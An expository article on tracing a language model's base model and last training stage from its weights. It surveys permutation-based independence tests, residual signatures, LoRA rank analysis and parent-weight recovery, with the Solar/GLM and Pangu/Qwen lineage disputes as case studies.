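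The last batches were not always the best retained. In one set-up, Bergsma and colleagues cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the final model did best on batches from before the cut. They then trained ten models, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text inserted in a different tenth of the run. The model that saw this text at the point where the retention curve predicted it would help most ended up best at code. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the latest stage left the clearest mark, since a final stage at a tiny learning rate may leave less than the one before it.

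### Different weights, same behaviour

Every change to the weights of the two-weight model changes what it computes, but some changes to a neural network's weights have no such effect. For example, swapping two hidden units (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output) in the same layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, leaves the network's computation unchanged. A layer with 4,096 hidden units therefore has 4,096 factorial equivalent arrangements, a number with about 13,000 digits.

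Many networks can also be rescaled without changing their function. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that, apart from swapping and rescaling, no sufficiently regular transformation of the whole weight space leaves every ReLU network's function unchanged. Particular networks can still have other equivalents. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a unit that always outputs zero. Its incoming weight can be 0 with a bias (an added constant) of either 0 or −1, and neither swapping nor rescaling turns one version into the other.

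Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more of this freedom. Their attention layers compute how strongly each token draws on the others by multiplying two sets of numbers, queries and keys. Zhao and colleagues explain that in a standard attention layer, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the key weights without changing the product of the queries and keys. The value and output weights allow a similar exchange, and the attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer, can swap positions.

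An auditor therefore can't determine a model's weights from its behaviour, even with unlimited queries. A large difference in weights also need not come from training. Renumbering the hidden units of a downloaded model, for example, produces a file that looks very different from the original but behaves identically. Before reporting that two models are unrelated, the auditor has to check whether some renumbering or rescaling would align their weights.

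Ordinary training does not jump between sets of weights that produce the same behaviour, so the set a model ends up with can be evidence of where it started. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might multiply its input by ab and be trained until ab = 15. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of model to show that gradient descent with vanishingly small steps never changes a² − b². A model that starts at (4, 0) therefore keeps a² − b² = 16 and ends at (5, 3), while one that starts at (1, 1) ends with both weights at about 3.87. Both models multiply their input by 15, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart, but their final weights still reveal the starting value of a² − b².

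Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, looked for such conserved quantities in larger networks and worked out the complete list for a single attention layer. Ordinary SGD preserves these quantities only approximately because its steps have finite size, and the error falls with the square of the step size. Weight decay shrinks them at a rate that depends only on the decay schedule, so someone who knew the schedule could correct for it. Adam, however, from which AdamW derives, rescales the update to each weight separately. In a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when each layer of the linear network has a single weight. Since developers commonly fine-tune language models with AdamW, these quantities are unlikely to survive in most of the checkpoints that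 auditors examine.

A model's function can stop depending on its earlier training even when its weights still carry some trace of it. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analysed a two-layer linear network that was trained on one task, given a reset output layer, and then trained on another. The starting size of each layer's weights determined whether the final function favoured the features that pretraining had strengthened or didn't depend on pretraining at all. With very large starting weights, for instance, the fine-tuned function was the same whatever the first task had been. An auditor who sees no sign of an earlier training stage in a model's behaviour therefore can't take that as evidence that the stage never happened.

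### How much of the start deep networks keep

Das and colleagues tested whether training erases the scale of a network's starting weights. They multiplied the random starting weights of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, then trained each version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. If training erased the differences in scale, all the versions should have ended up equally accurate. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every version fitted its training pictures almost perfectly. Extending the training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 made practically no difference.

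Adam, AdamW and a newer optimiser called Muon reduced the spread from about 26 percentage points to between 4 and 5. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe reduced it to zero and gave the best accuracy, 94.2%. That recipe used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images.

| Training method | What sets the speed of forgetting |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD | steps × learning rate² / batch size |
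| SGD with weight decay | steps × learning rate × weight decay |
| Adam and its relatives | steps × learning rate |

Das and colleagues explain the differences with these three quantities, derived from simpler models. In their experiments with weight decay, the spread was still 17.4 points at a score of 0.94 but fell below 1 point at a score of 4.7. Neither a low training loss nor a long training run is therefore enough to show that a model no longer depends on its starting point.

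These experiments are limited evidence about language models because they used small image networks and varied only the overall scale of the starting weights. A spread of zero means only that this scale no longer affected accuracy. The individual weights may still contain other traces of their starting values.

### Why short fine-tuning leaves so much behind

The forgetting speeds above suggest that brief fine-tuning leaves most of a base model in place. The fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 scores 0.03 on the scale for Adam, while the Adam runs of Das and colleagues score roughly 90, about three thousand times as much. The gap is very large, though the two kinds of network are too different for an exact comparison.

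The size of the network also affects how much of the base model survives fine-tuning. When weights move only a little, a network behaves almost like a linear model, in which each training example contributes a fixed direction of change. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and measured a mean weight drift below 0.011 in every group of parameters. In the linear approximation, training one output through a single position in the text on N examples can change the weights in at most N directions, so 10,000 examples would leave nearly all of the 8 billion directions unchanged. Most of the training signal was confined to far fewer directions, between 1.5 and 5.2 by their measure.

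A direction here is a pattern of change across all the weights, so every weight may still change a little. The limit holds strictly only for plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaling can move the weights outside the directions set by the examples, although a short run still makes few updates.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, give a bound on how far fine-tuning with squared error can move a model:

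distance moved ≤ 2 × sensitivity × starting error × training time

Sensitivity is the most that the outputs can change for a given change in the weights. A pretrained model often begins fairly close to the behaviour its developer wants, so its starting error is small, and a short run keeps the last factor small too. The bound grows steadily with time, but levels off if the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights toward zero, and so away from the base model.

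Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning did not behave like a linear model. A long or aggressive run can move the weights far from where they started. Fine-tuning can mean an afternoon's run on a few thousand examples or the trillions of extra tokens used to train Apertus 1.5. An auditor who knows only that a release is "fine-tuned" should find out how far its weights have moved before relying on traces of the base model.

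## Finding the base model

To find a suspect model's base model, an auditor lists the likely candidates and checks whether the suspect inherited its weights from any of them. Short fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so the suspect should resemble its true base much more closely than it resembles other models of the same design. But separately trained models also resemble one another in some ways, so the auditor has to know how similar unrelated models usually are before treating a high similarity score as evidence of inheritance.

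### Why unrelated models don't match

Developers who train the same architecture from scratch start from different random numbers. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare the resulting models, treats each model's weights as one long list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of both lists (a list's size is the square root of its summed squares). Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For two lists of n independent random numbers centred on zero, the score is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.0002 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

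Training doesn't make the two models' weights match, even if both developers use the same data. Both models may learn to recognise dates, for instance, but the hidden unit that does this isn't fixed in advance. It could be unit 12 in one model and unit 3,041 in the other, in which case weights at the same position in the two models have different functions.

The weights of unrelated models are somewhat more similar than random numbers would be. Thakur and Khoury measured a cosine similarity of 0.089 between Meta's Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, a separately trained reproduction of the original LLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The similarity between Llama 2 and its chat version is about 0.99. This gap is easy to see only while the hidden units keep their original numbering. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the chat version's hidden units, which doesn't affect its behaviour, the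 similarity fell by 0.993.

A model's random starting weights can also leave a trace in its behaviour. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained transformers. One network with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted the same token after 6.35% of the inputs. When the same architecture was initialized with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, it predicted another token after 10.2% of inputs. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style network, where no token reached 0.1%. Li and colleagues found that these biases persist through training, and their method SeedPrint uses them to tell apart models that differ only in their seed. SeedPrint requires running the model, so it doesn't provide weights-only evidence.

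### A test that shuffles the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if the models had independent random starts. The test treats the starting weights as random and everything else, including the data and its order, as fixed.

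To reject the hypothesis, an auditor needs to know how similar two independent models would be. Training many fresh copies of the candidate would show this, but it would take far too much compute. Zhu and colleagues instead make copies by shuffling the candidate's hidden units, which takes almost none. Random initialisation makes every ordering of a layer's hidden units equally likely. Common optimisers such as SGD and Adam also treat a unit the same way whatever its position, so shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. A shuffled copy of the trained candidate was therefore exactly as likely to come out of training as the candidate itself, a property statisticians call exchangeability.

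The auditor measures how similar the candidate is to the suspect, then repeats the measurement with T shuffled copies of the candidate, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to the suspect as the real candidate) / (T + 1)

with any ties broken at random. If the models are independent, the real candidate is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 99 copies, it comes first by luck once in a hundred times, and p is then 0.01. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of the candidate, its hidden units still stand in the candidate's order, so the unshuffled candidate should come first.

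This p-value is exact, meaning that two independent models have exactly a 1% chance of producing a result of 0.01, whatever data either developer used. A shuffled copy contains the same weight values as the original, so any similarity that comes only from their typical size or spread also appears in the copies and can't produce a low p-value. The guarantee holds however the suspect was trained, but it requires the candidate's training to have treated hidden units alike. This would not be the case if, for example, the developer had set a different learning rate for each unit based on its index.

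With 99 copies p can't fall below 0.01, and more copies take more computing. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. It takes the matrix leading into a layer's hidden units, which has one row per unit, and computes the cosine similarity of every row in the candidate with every row in the suspect. It then finds the one-to-one matching of rows with the highest total similarity, and checks whether this matching pairs unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

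r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of hidden units. If a layer has five units and the matching swaps only the third and fourth, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For unrelated models the matching is a random shuffle and r is near zero. In a real layer with thousands of units, even a modest correlation would be wildly improbable by chance. Each layer can be shuffled separately without disturbing the others, so the layers give independent p-values, and the software combines them into one.

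Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B. The models form 210 pairs, 69 of which share an ancestor according to public documentation. The table gives some of the p-values for pairs that include Llama 2 7B.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Documented relation | Distance, 99 shuffles | Row matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (the first generation) | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 |
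| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Descendant | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Descendant | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Descendant, through CodeLlama | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

For all 69 related pairs, the row-matching test gave p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. Llemma is the most demanding case because its training after Llama 2 covered 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's own training. When p-values are this small, a mistake such as comparing the wrong files is much more likely than a coincidence.

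The same method worked on Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from the French company Mistral, whose origin had been less clear. The p-value against Llama 2 70B was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Miqu, but 0.57 for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture.

A harder check on false alarms is to compare two models that differ in little but their random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and tested them at four points up to 18 billion tokens. Four versions of the test gave sixteen p-values, the lowest of which was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many. These training runs were short by current standards, but the exact tests' guarantee on the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the length of training.

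Simpler comparisons did worse. LLaMA 7B and Amber were both closer to Llama 2 in next-token probabilities than CodeLlama was, so an auditor relying on outputs would have picked the wrong relatives. Earlier researchers had dismissed the plain distance between weights because some related pairs are farther apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same distance and got the right answer for every pair. They suspect this worked because they compared each distance with what shuffled copies of the same weights would give by chance.

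A low p-value shows that two models are related, but not how. Vicuna v1.5 and CodeLlama were both derived from Llama 2, and they fail the independence test just as a model and its own fine-tune do. So a match with Llama 2 leaves open whether the suspect's developer started from Llama 2 itself or from one of its many descendants. The auditor has to test those descendants too and see which is closest. Even the closest match doesn't show which of the two models came first.

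### When the architecture or the numbering has changed

Row matching requires both models to have the same number of hidden units in the same order. Pruning removes units or whole layers, and reordering the units would make the test miss a derived model even though its outputs stay the same. Someone may also alter the weights to hide a model's origin, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

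Zhu and colleagues' second test works even if someone has renumbered the suspect model's hidden units. In most current language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, a "gate" value and an "up" value, which come from separate matrices. Anyone who renumbers the units has to renumber both matrices in the same way, or the model stops working. The auditor runs the candidate and the suspect on the same text and records the two values for every unit. The software then matches the candidate's units to the suspect's twice, once by gate values and once by up values, and compares the two matchings. If the models are related and the gate values pair unit 5 of the candidate with unit 812 of the suspect, the up values should pair them too. If the models are unrelated, the two matchings should agree only by chance.

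This test runs the models, so it goes beyond weights-only evidence. Its output isn't a proven p-value, but it behaved like one in practice, with results close to evenly spread for the 141 independent pairs and below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all the related pairs.

The test can also compare individual layers, so it is useful for models that inherited only some of their parts. Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which of the 8B model's 32 layers supplied the 3B model's 28 layers. They also found that the 8,192 hidden units kept in the first layer came from throughout the original 14,336. Row matching on single matrices also showed partial inheritance in StripedHyena, a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. In the first block, the attention query matrices matched with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the gate and up matrices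 had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, as expected for unrelated matrices.

In one experiment, they replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward layers (the layers that contain these hidden units) in turn with a new layer twice as wide, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the old layer's outputs. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2, with the weakest result at about 10⁻²⁶, even though none of the new weights came from Llama 2. A match in a single layer may therefore show only that the layer computes the same thing as the original, and the auditor needs the other layers to show that the model as a whole inherited its weights.

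### Removing what all trained models share

Thakur and Khoury's method, centered residual signatures, deals with the numbering problem without running either model. Each feed-forward layer in a transformer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input. The method multiplies the matrix that leads out of the hidden units by the one that leads into them. This gives a square matrix M, with a row and a column for each of the d numbers passed between layers. The hidden units drop out of this product, so renumbering or rescaling them doesn't change M.

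M can't be compared directly, because training gives it a component that all such models share. Its diagonal entries tend to move together, usually below zero, so part of M looks like a multiple of the identity matrix I. Networks that Thakur and Khoury trained without residual connections didn't develop this pattern. Centring means subtracting it:

E = M − (trace of M / d) × I

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here are two small matrices that could come from unrelated models, before and after centring.

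```
            M                     E
model A   -0.5   0.2           -0.1   0.2
           0.1  -0.3            0.1   0.1

model B   -0.4   0.0            0.1   0.0
           0.2  -0.6            0.2  -0.1
```

The two versions of M have a cosine similarity of 0.86, entirely because both have negative numbers on the diagonal. The two versions of E have a similarity of exactly 0.

To compare two models, the software computes E for every layer of both, finds the best one-to-one pairing of layers, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. It reduces the contribution of any layer whose shared diagonal pattern is unusually weak, because the comparison is less reliable there. The average is the lineage score, which is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. The auditor declares the suspect related if its score is higher than that of every independent model tested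 against the same reference.

Thakur and Khoury report an AUROC of 1.0 on two controlled benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1.0 means every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The first benchmark had 52 pairs of small residual networks, and the second had 45 pairs of GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories.

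| GPT-2-style models | Average lineage score |
|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.999 |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 |

These cases were easy, as plain cosine similarity of the weights also reached 1.0 on both benchmarks. On the GPT-2-style models, the method's score reached 1.0 even without centring, which only lowered the similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The method's extra complexity is justified when someone has renumbered or rescaled the hidden units. The language models came from only three starting models, which is a small sample for setting a threshold.

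The evidence from full-size models is more limited than it first appears. Thakur and Khoury report 100% accuracy across six families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but for matching incoming matrices to outgoing matrices within a single model. This result shows that the shared diagonal pattern is widespread. The pattern can't identify related models, and when they tried to use it that way, the AUROC was 0.417, slightly worse than guessing.

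The test of ancestry on public models covers only one family. Compared with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored within 0.0004 of zero. CodeLlama's score is low because its developers trained it much further, but it is still hundreds of times higher than the score of any independent model. With only seven models for comparison, the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 8 however wide the gap, but the size of the gap is persuasive for Llama 2. For an unusual architecture, there may be no independent models to compare with.

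### Why distillation doesn't show

Zhu and colleagues, like Thakur and Khoury, count a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher. For the shuffling test, this follows from the fact that it checks only for the order of the teacher's hidden units. Shuffling those units doesn't change the teacher's outputs, so a student that learned only from the outputs can't have picked up the order of the units.

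The distilled students in the GPT-2-style benchmark scored no higher than independent models. They imitated their teachers only loosely, matching the teacher's top token 79% of the time, just 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. But even a closer match in outputs wouldn't require a student's hidden units to be in the same order as its teacher's. An auditor who finds no kinship therefore can't rule out distillation.

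Whether a distilled model can be traced to its teacher through its weights depends on the student's starting weights. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2 as a relative of GPT-2, and their test linked the two with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³. We would expect this result if DistilGPT2's developers had built it from some of GPT-2's layers before training it on GPT-2's outputs.

A model's outputs can point to a different relative than its weights do. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 165 models by the probabilities of a single output token. Cogito v2.1, whose developers started from DeepSeek V3, came out nearest to three DeepSeek models. But a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron documented as descending from Llama 3.3 came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so an auditor with only the outputs would have named the wrong base. The paper attributes this result to heavy later training.

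### Two public accusations

In January 2026, a comparison of weights led to a dispute over whether Upstage, a Korean company, had built its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one. Upstage had released the model as its own and was competing in a South Korean national project to develop foundation models, which was due to eliminate one of five teams that month. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of a rival company, Sionic AI, had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the LayerNorm weights of Solar Open 100B and those of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage held a public verification meeting in Seoul. According to Digital Today, it also said that it had reused some open-source code from Hugging Face for running the model, which the licence allows, and had corrected the licence notice.

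LayerNorm weights are a poor choice for this comparison. They rescale the numbers passing between layers, one weight for each, and developers usually start them all at 1. Most stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If two lists have the same average m and the same spread s around it, but are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is about

m² / (m² + s²)

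With an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, this comes to 0.96.

Sionic AI later published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It subtracted each list's average before comparing, which turns cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation. It also added comparisons with Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model from Microsoft, and INTELLECT-3, which its developers had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air.

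| LayerNorm weights compared | Cosine similarity | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the original measure, Microsoft's model was closer to GLM than Solar was. Solar's layers also matched GLM's layers about as well at different depths (0.94) as at the same depth (0.95), whereas a fine-tuned model's layers should match best at the same depth. The shuffling test would have revealed the problem too, because randomly reordering one list doesn't change its average or spread, so the similarity would have stayed near 0.95.

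Sionic AI withdrew its conclusion that Solar derives from GLM, but added that LayerNorm weights, which make up about 0.0002% of the model, aren't enough on their own to establish whether it does. This is slightly too cautious, because a correlation of 0.01 does count against ordinary fine-tuning. INTELLECT-3 kept a correlation of about 1.00 even though its training had changed over 90% of these weights in the first few layers. The low correlation is weaker evidence against a much longer run of further training.

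The other dispute concerns a statistic that already had its averages removed. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. HonestAGI said Huawei had made it by "upcycling", which means copying an ordinary model's layers into the experts and training the result further.

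The claim comes from Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). They computed the standard deviation of each query, key, value and output matrix in every attention layer, which gives four sequences per model with one number per layer. They then correlated each of Pangu's sequences with Qwen's corresponding sequence. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found that several documented descendants kept nearly the same sequences as their parents, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own models.

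Huawei's research lab denied the claim a day later. It called Pangu its own independent work and said it had not built the model by further training another company's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Critics had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei replied that it had properly licensed and marked the open-source components it used, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. A copied notice is evidence of copied code, but a developer can use copied code with weights of any origin. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and neither side's public statements settled where the weights came from.

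The correlation of 0.927 was unusual enough to justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence of inherited weights. Other models correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, which shows that these sequences tend to rise and fall together, and with only one number per layer, two models have few places to differ. Pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and many of those models differ in size, so one can't simply be a fine-tuned copy of another.

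Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested the same statistic in *Who Built This Model?*, a study of more than 110 pairs of open models. Like Yoon and colleagues, they found that pairs with a common base scored high. But the scores of independently trained pairs overlapped noticeably with those of pairs from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, which share a developer and training recipe.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that separates these two groups better, using the square root of the summed squared weights in each matrix. For a matrix whose average weight is near zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which does not affect a correlation. The improvement probably comes largely from also including the feed-forward matrices. The measure is also meant to score models from the same series higher than independent ones. This helps to identify a model's maker,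 but it means that a high score does not necessarily show that two models share a base. For Pangu and Qwen, matching individual rows of the attention matrices, where their shapes allow it, would test for inheritance much more directly than comparing the spread of whole matrices.

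## Identifying the last kind of training

An auditor who has found the base model can look for the last kind of training by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. The difference combines all the weight changes made after the base model, so it isolates the last stage only when the base is the suspect model's immediate parent.

### The rank test

LoRA is the easiest kind of training to recognise. A run at rank r adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. This product has rank at most r, however many entries it changes.

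To measure the rank, the auditor computes the singular value decomposition of the difference. This splits the matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each a column multiplied by a row, and lists their sizes, called singular values, from largest to smallest. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values. After a rank-16 LoRA run, at most 16 are nonzero, apart from rounding error, so a graph of them falls sharply after the sixteenth. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen count the singular values above a small threshold and use the count as the distance between two models when they arrange models into family trees.

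Summary measures of rank are a less reliable guide to the LoRA rank setting than the position of the drop in singular values. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by several methods, always with rank-32 LoRA. The effective rank, a measure that counts a weak direction as less than one, averaged about 16 after supervised fine-tuning and 24.5 after DPO (direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training). An auditor who took the effective rank for the LoRA setting would have underestimated it in both cases.

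Two consecutive LoRA runs, at ranks r₁ and r₂, change each weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most r₁ + r₂. The same limit applies to the difference between two siblings fine-tuned separately with LoRA. But the rank doesn't measure the number of stages, because a developer can keep training the same adapter (the pair of thin matrices) on new data without changing its rank. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter first on maths solutions and then on everyday instructions, so the total change has rank at most 32. In other runs, Sheikh merged the adapter into the weights after the maths stage and trained a new one, so the total change has rank at most 64.

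Ordinary full fine-tuning doesn't produce a sharp fall in the singular values of the weight difference. Every token in a batch adds the product of one column and one row to a matrix's gradient, so a batch of 32 examples with 500 tokens each adds 16,000 such products, far more than the 4,096 directions available. Adam's rescaling then breaks up any low-rank pattern that remains. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) examined weight differences from reinforcement learning and found one large singular value, a quick drop over the next few, and then a long, almost straight decline. A clean fall after the sixteenth value in every matrix therefore rules out ordinary full fine-tuning, but not full fine-tuning that someone later compressed to 16 directions.

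### What hides a low rank

A high rank proves much less, because several common operations can hide a low one. The 3 by 3 rank-one update shown earlier has singular values of 0.092, 0 and 0. After rounding to the nearest 0.05, the update then has singular values of 0.092, 0.038 and 0. The largest is the same to three decimal places, but the rank has risen from one to two.

Real checkpoints have the same problem on a finer grid. Most developers release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding erases changes smaller than 0.00006. The totals that Nikolich and colleagues report imply that supervised fine-tuning typically changed each adapted weight by roughly 0.0001, which would mostly survive rounding. Reinforcement learning typically changed each one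 by only about 0.00001. Merging the reinforcement learning adapter into a bfloat16 checkpoint would leave most weights unchanged, and the scattered changes to the rest would blur or hide the drop after the 32nd singular value.

Coarser formats can exaggerate changes as well as hide them. *Draw Once* (2026) examined the conversion from bfloat16 to an 8-bit format in nine checkpoints and found that about 6.2% of the matrix weights lay exactly halfway between two adjacent 8-bit values. Even a tiny update to one of these weights can move its rounded value from one 8-bit value to the other. If the suspect model is quantized, an auditor should quantize the base model in the same way before subtracting, but these jumps will remain.

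Merging two LoRA siblings by averaging gives a model whose difference from the base has rank at most r₁ + r₂, but averaging a LoRA child with a fully fine-tuned sibling usually makes that difference full rank. Later full fine-tuning also makes it full rank. The LoRA directions still stand out if they are stronger than anything the later training added, so the auditor should look for a step in the graph of singular values even if none is near zero.

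Another sign of LoRA appears among the strongest directions, where mild rounding does less damage. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) decomposed the whole fine-tuned matrix instead of its difference from the base matrix, and compared the strongest directions of the two matrices. LoRA had introduced strong directions that resembled none of the base model's, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning had introduced none, and neither had a LoRA run on Llama 2 7B at rank 2,048, which looked much like full fine-tuning. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) gives a formula for how strong a LoRA update must be to produce an intruder, and its prediction was within a factor of two for 82.2% of layers. An intruder dimension is therefore evidence of LoRA, but its absence doesn't rule LoRA out.

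### Recovering a hidden parent from its children

The rank test needs the base model, which the developer may never have released. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to reconstruct it from several of its LoRA children, even after their developers have merged the adapters into the weights. For each matrix, the auditor has W₁, W₂ and so on, where

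Wᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ

and needs to find W, which all the children share.

Two children are not enough to identify the parent. Suppose the parent's matrix W is 3 by 3, child 1 adds 1 to its first diagonal entry, and child 2 adds 1 to its second. A false parent with both entries already raised by 1 fits equally well, because child 1 would then have lowered the second entry and child 2 the first, and both changes still have rank one. A third child that adds 1 to the third diagonal entry of W differs from the false parent in all three diagonal entries. That change has rank three, so the auditor can reject the false parent.

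The method, Spectral DeTuning, works on each matrix separately:

1. Average the children to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each child, and keep only the r strongest directions of the result as an estimate of that child's LoRA update.
3. Subtract each estimated update from its child, and average the results to get a new guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

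Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen start by keeping one direction and raise the limit in stages up to r. With Stable Diffusion, an image generator, over 95% of layers then reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or lower, compared with under 40% without the staging. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ means that each weight is off by about 0.00000001.

| Model | LoRA children used | Error of one child | Error of the children's average | Error after recovery |
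|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

Even the largest recovery error is thousands of times smaller than the gaps between bfloat16 numbers. The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic, because those children came from a public marketplace rather than from the experimenters. Recovery may have needed more Mistral children because they had all trained on random samples of the same dataset, and any change that all the children share is indistinguishable from part of the parent. Their rank of 64 may also have contributed, since higher ranks make the problem harder. In one set of runs with five ViT children, the error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, where the recovered matrix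 was hardly closer to the parent than an ordinary child is.

An auditor who doesn't know the LoRA ranks can infer them by subtracting one sibling's weights from another's. This cancels the parent's weights and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two siblings' LoRA ranks. If three siblings differ pairwise by ranks 24, 40 and 48, the smallest LoRA ranks that fit are 8, 16 and 32. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen tested this on hundreds of combinations and recovered the correct ranks every time. The same comparison can identify a model from another family. When they added a child of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the children of version 1.5, it differed from all of them by a matrix of full rank.

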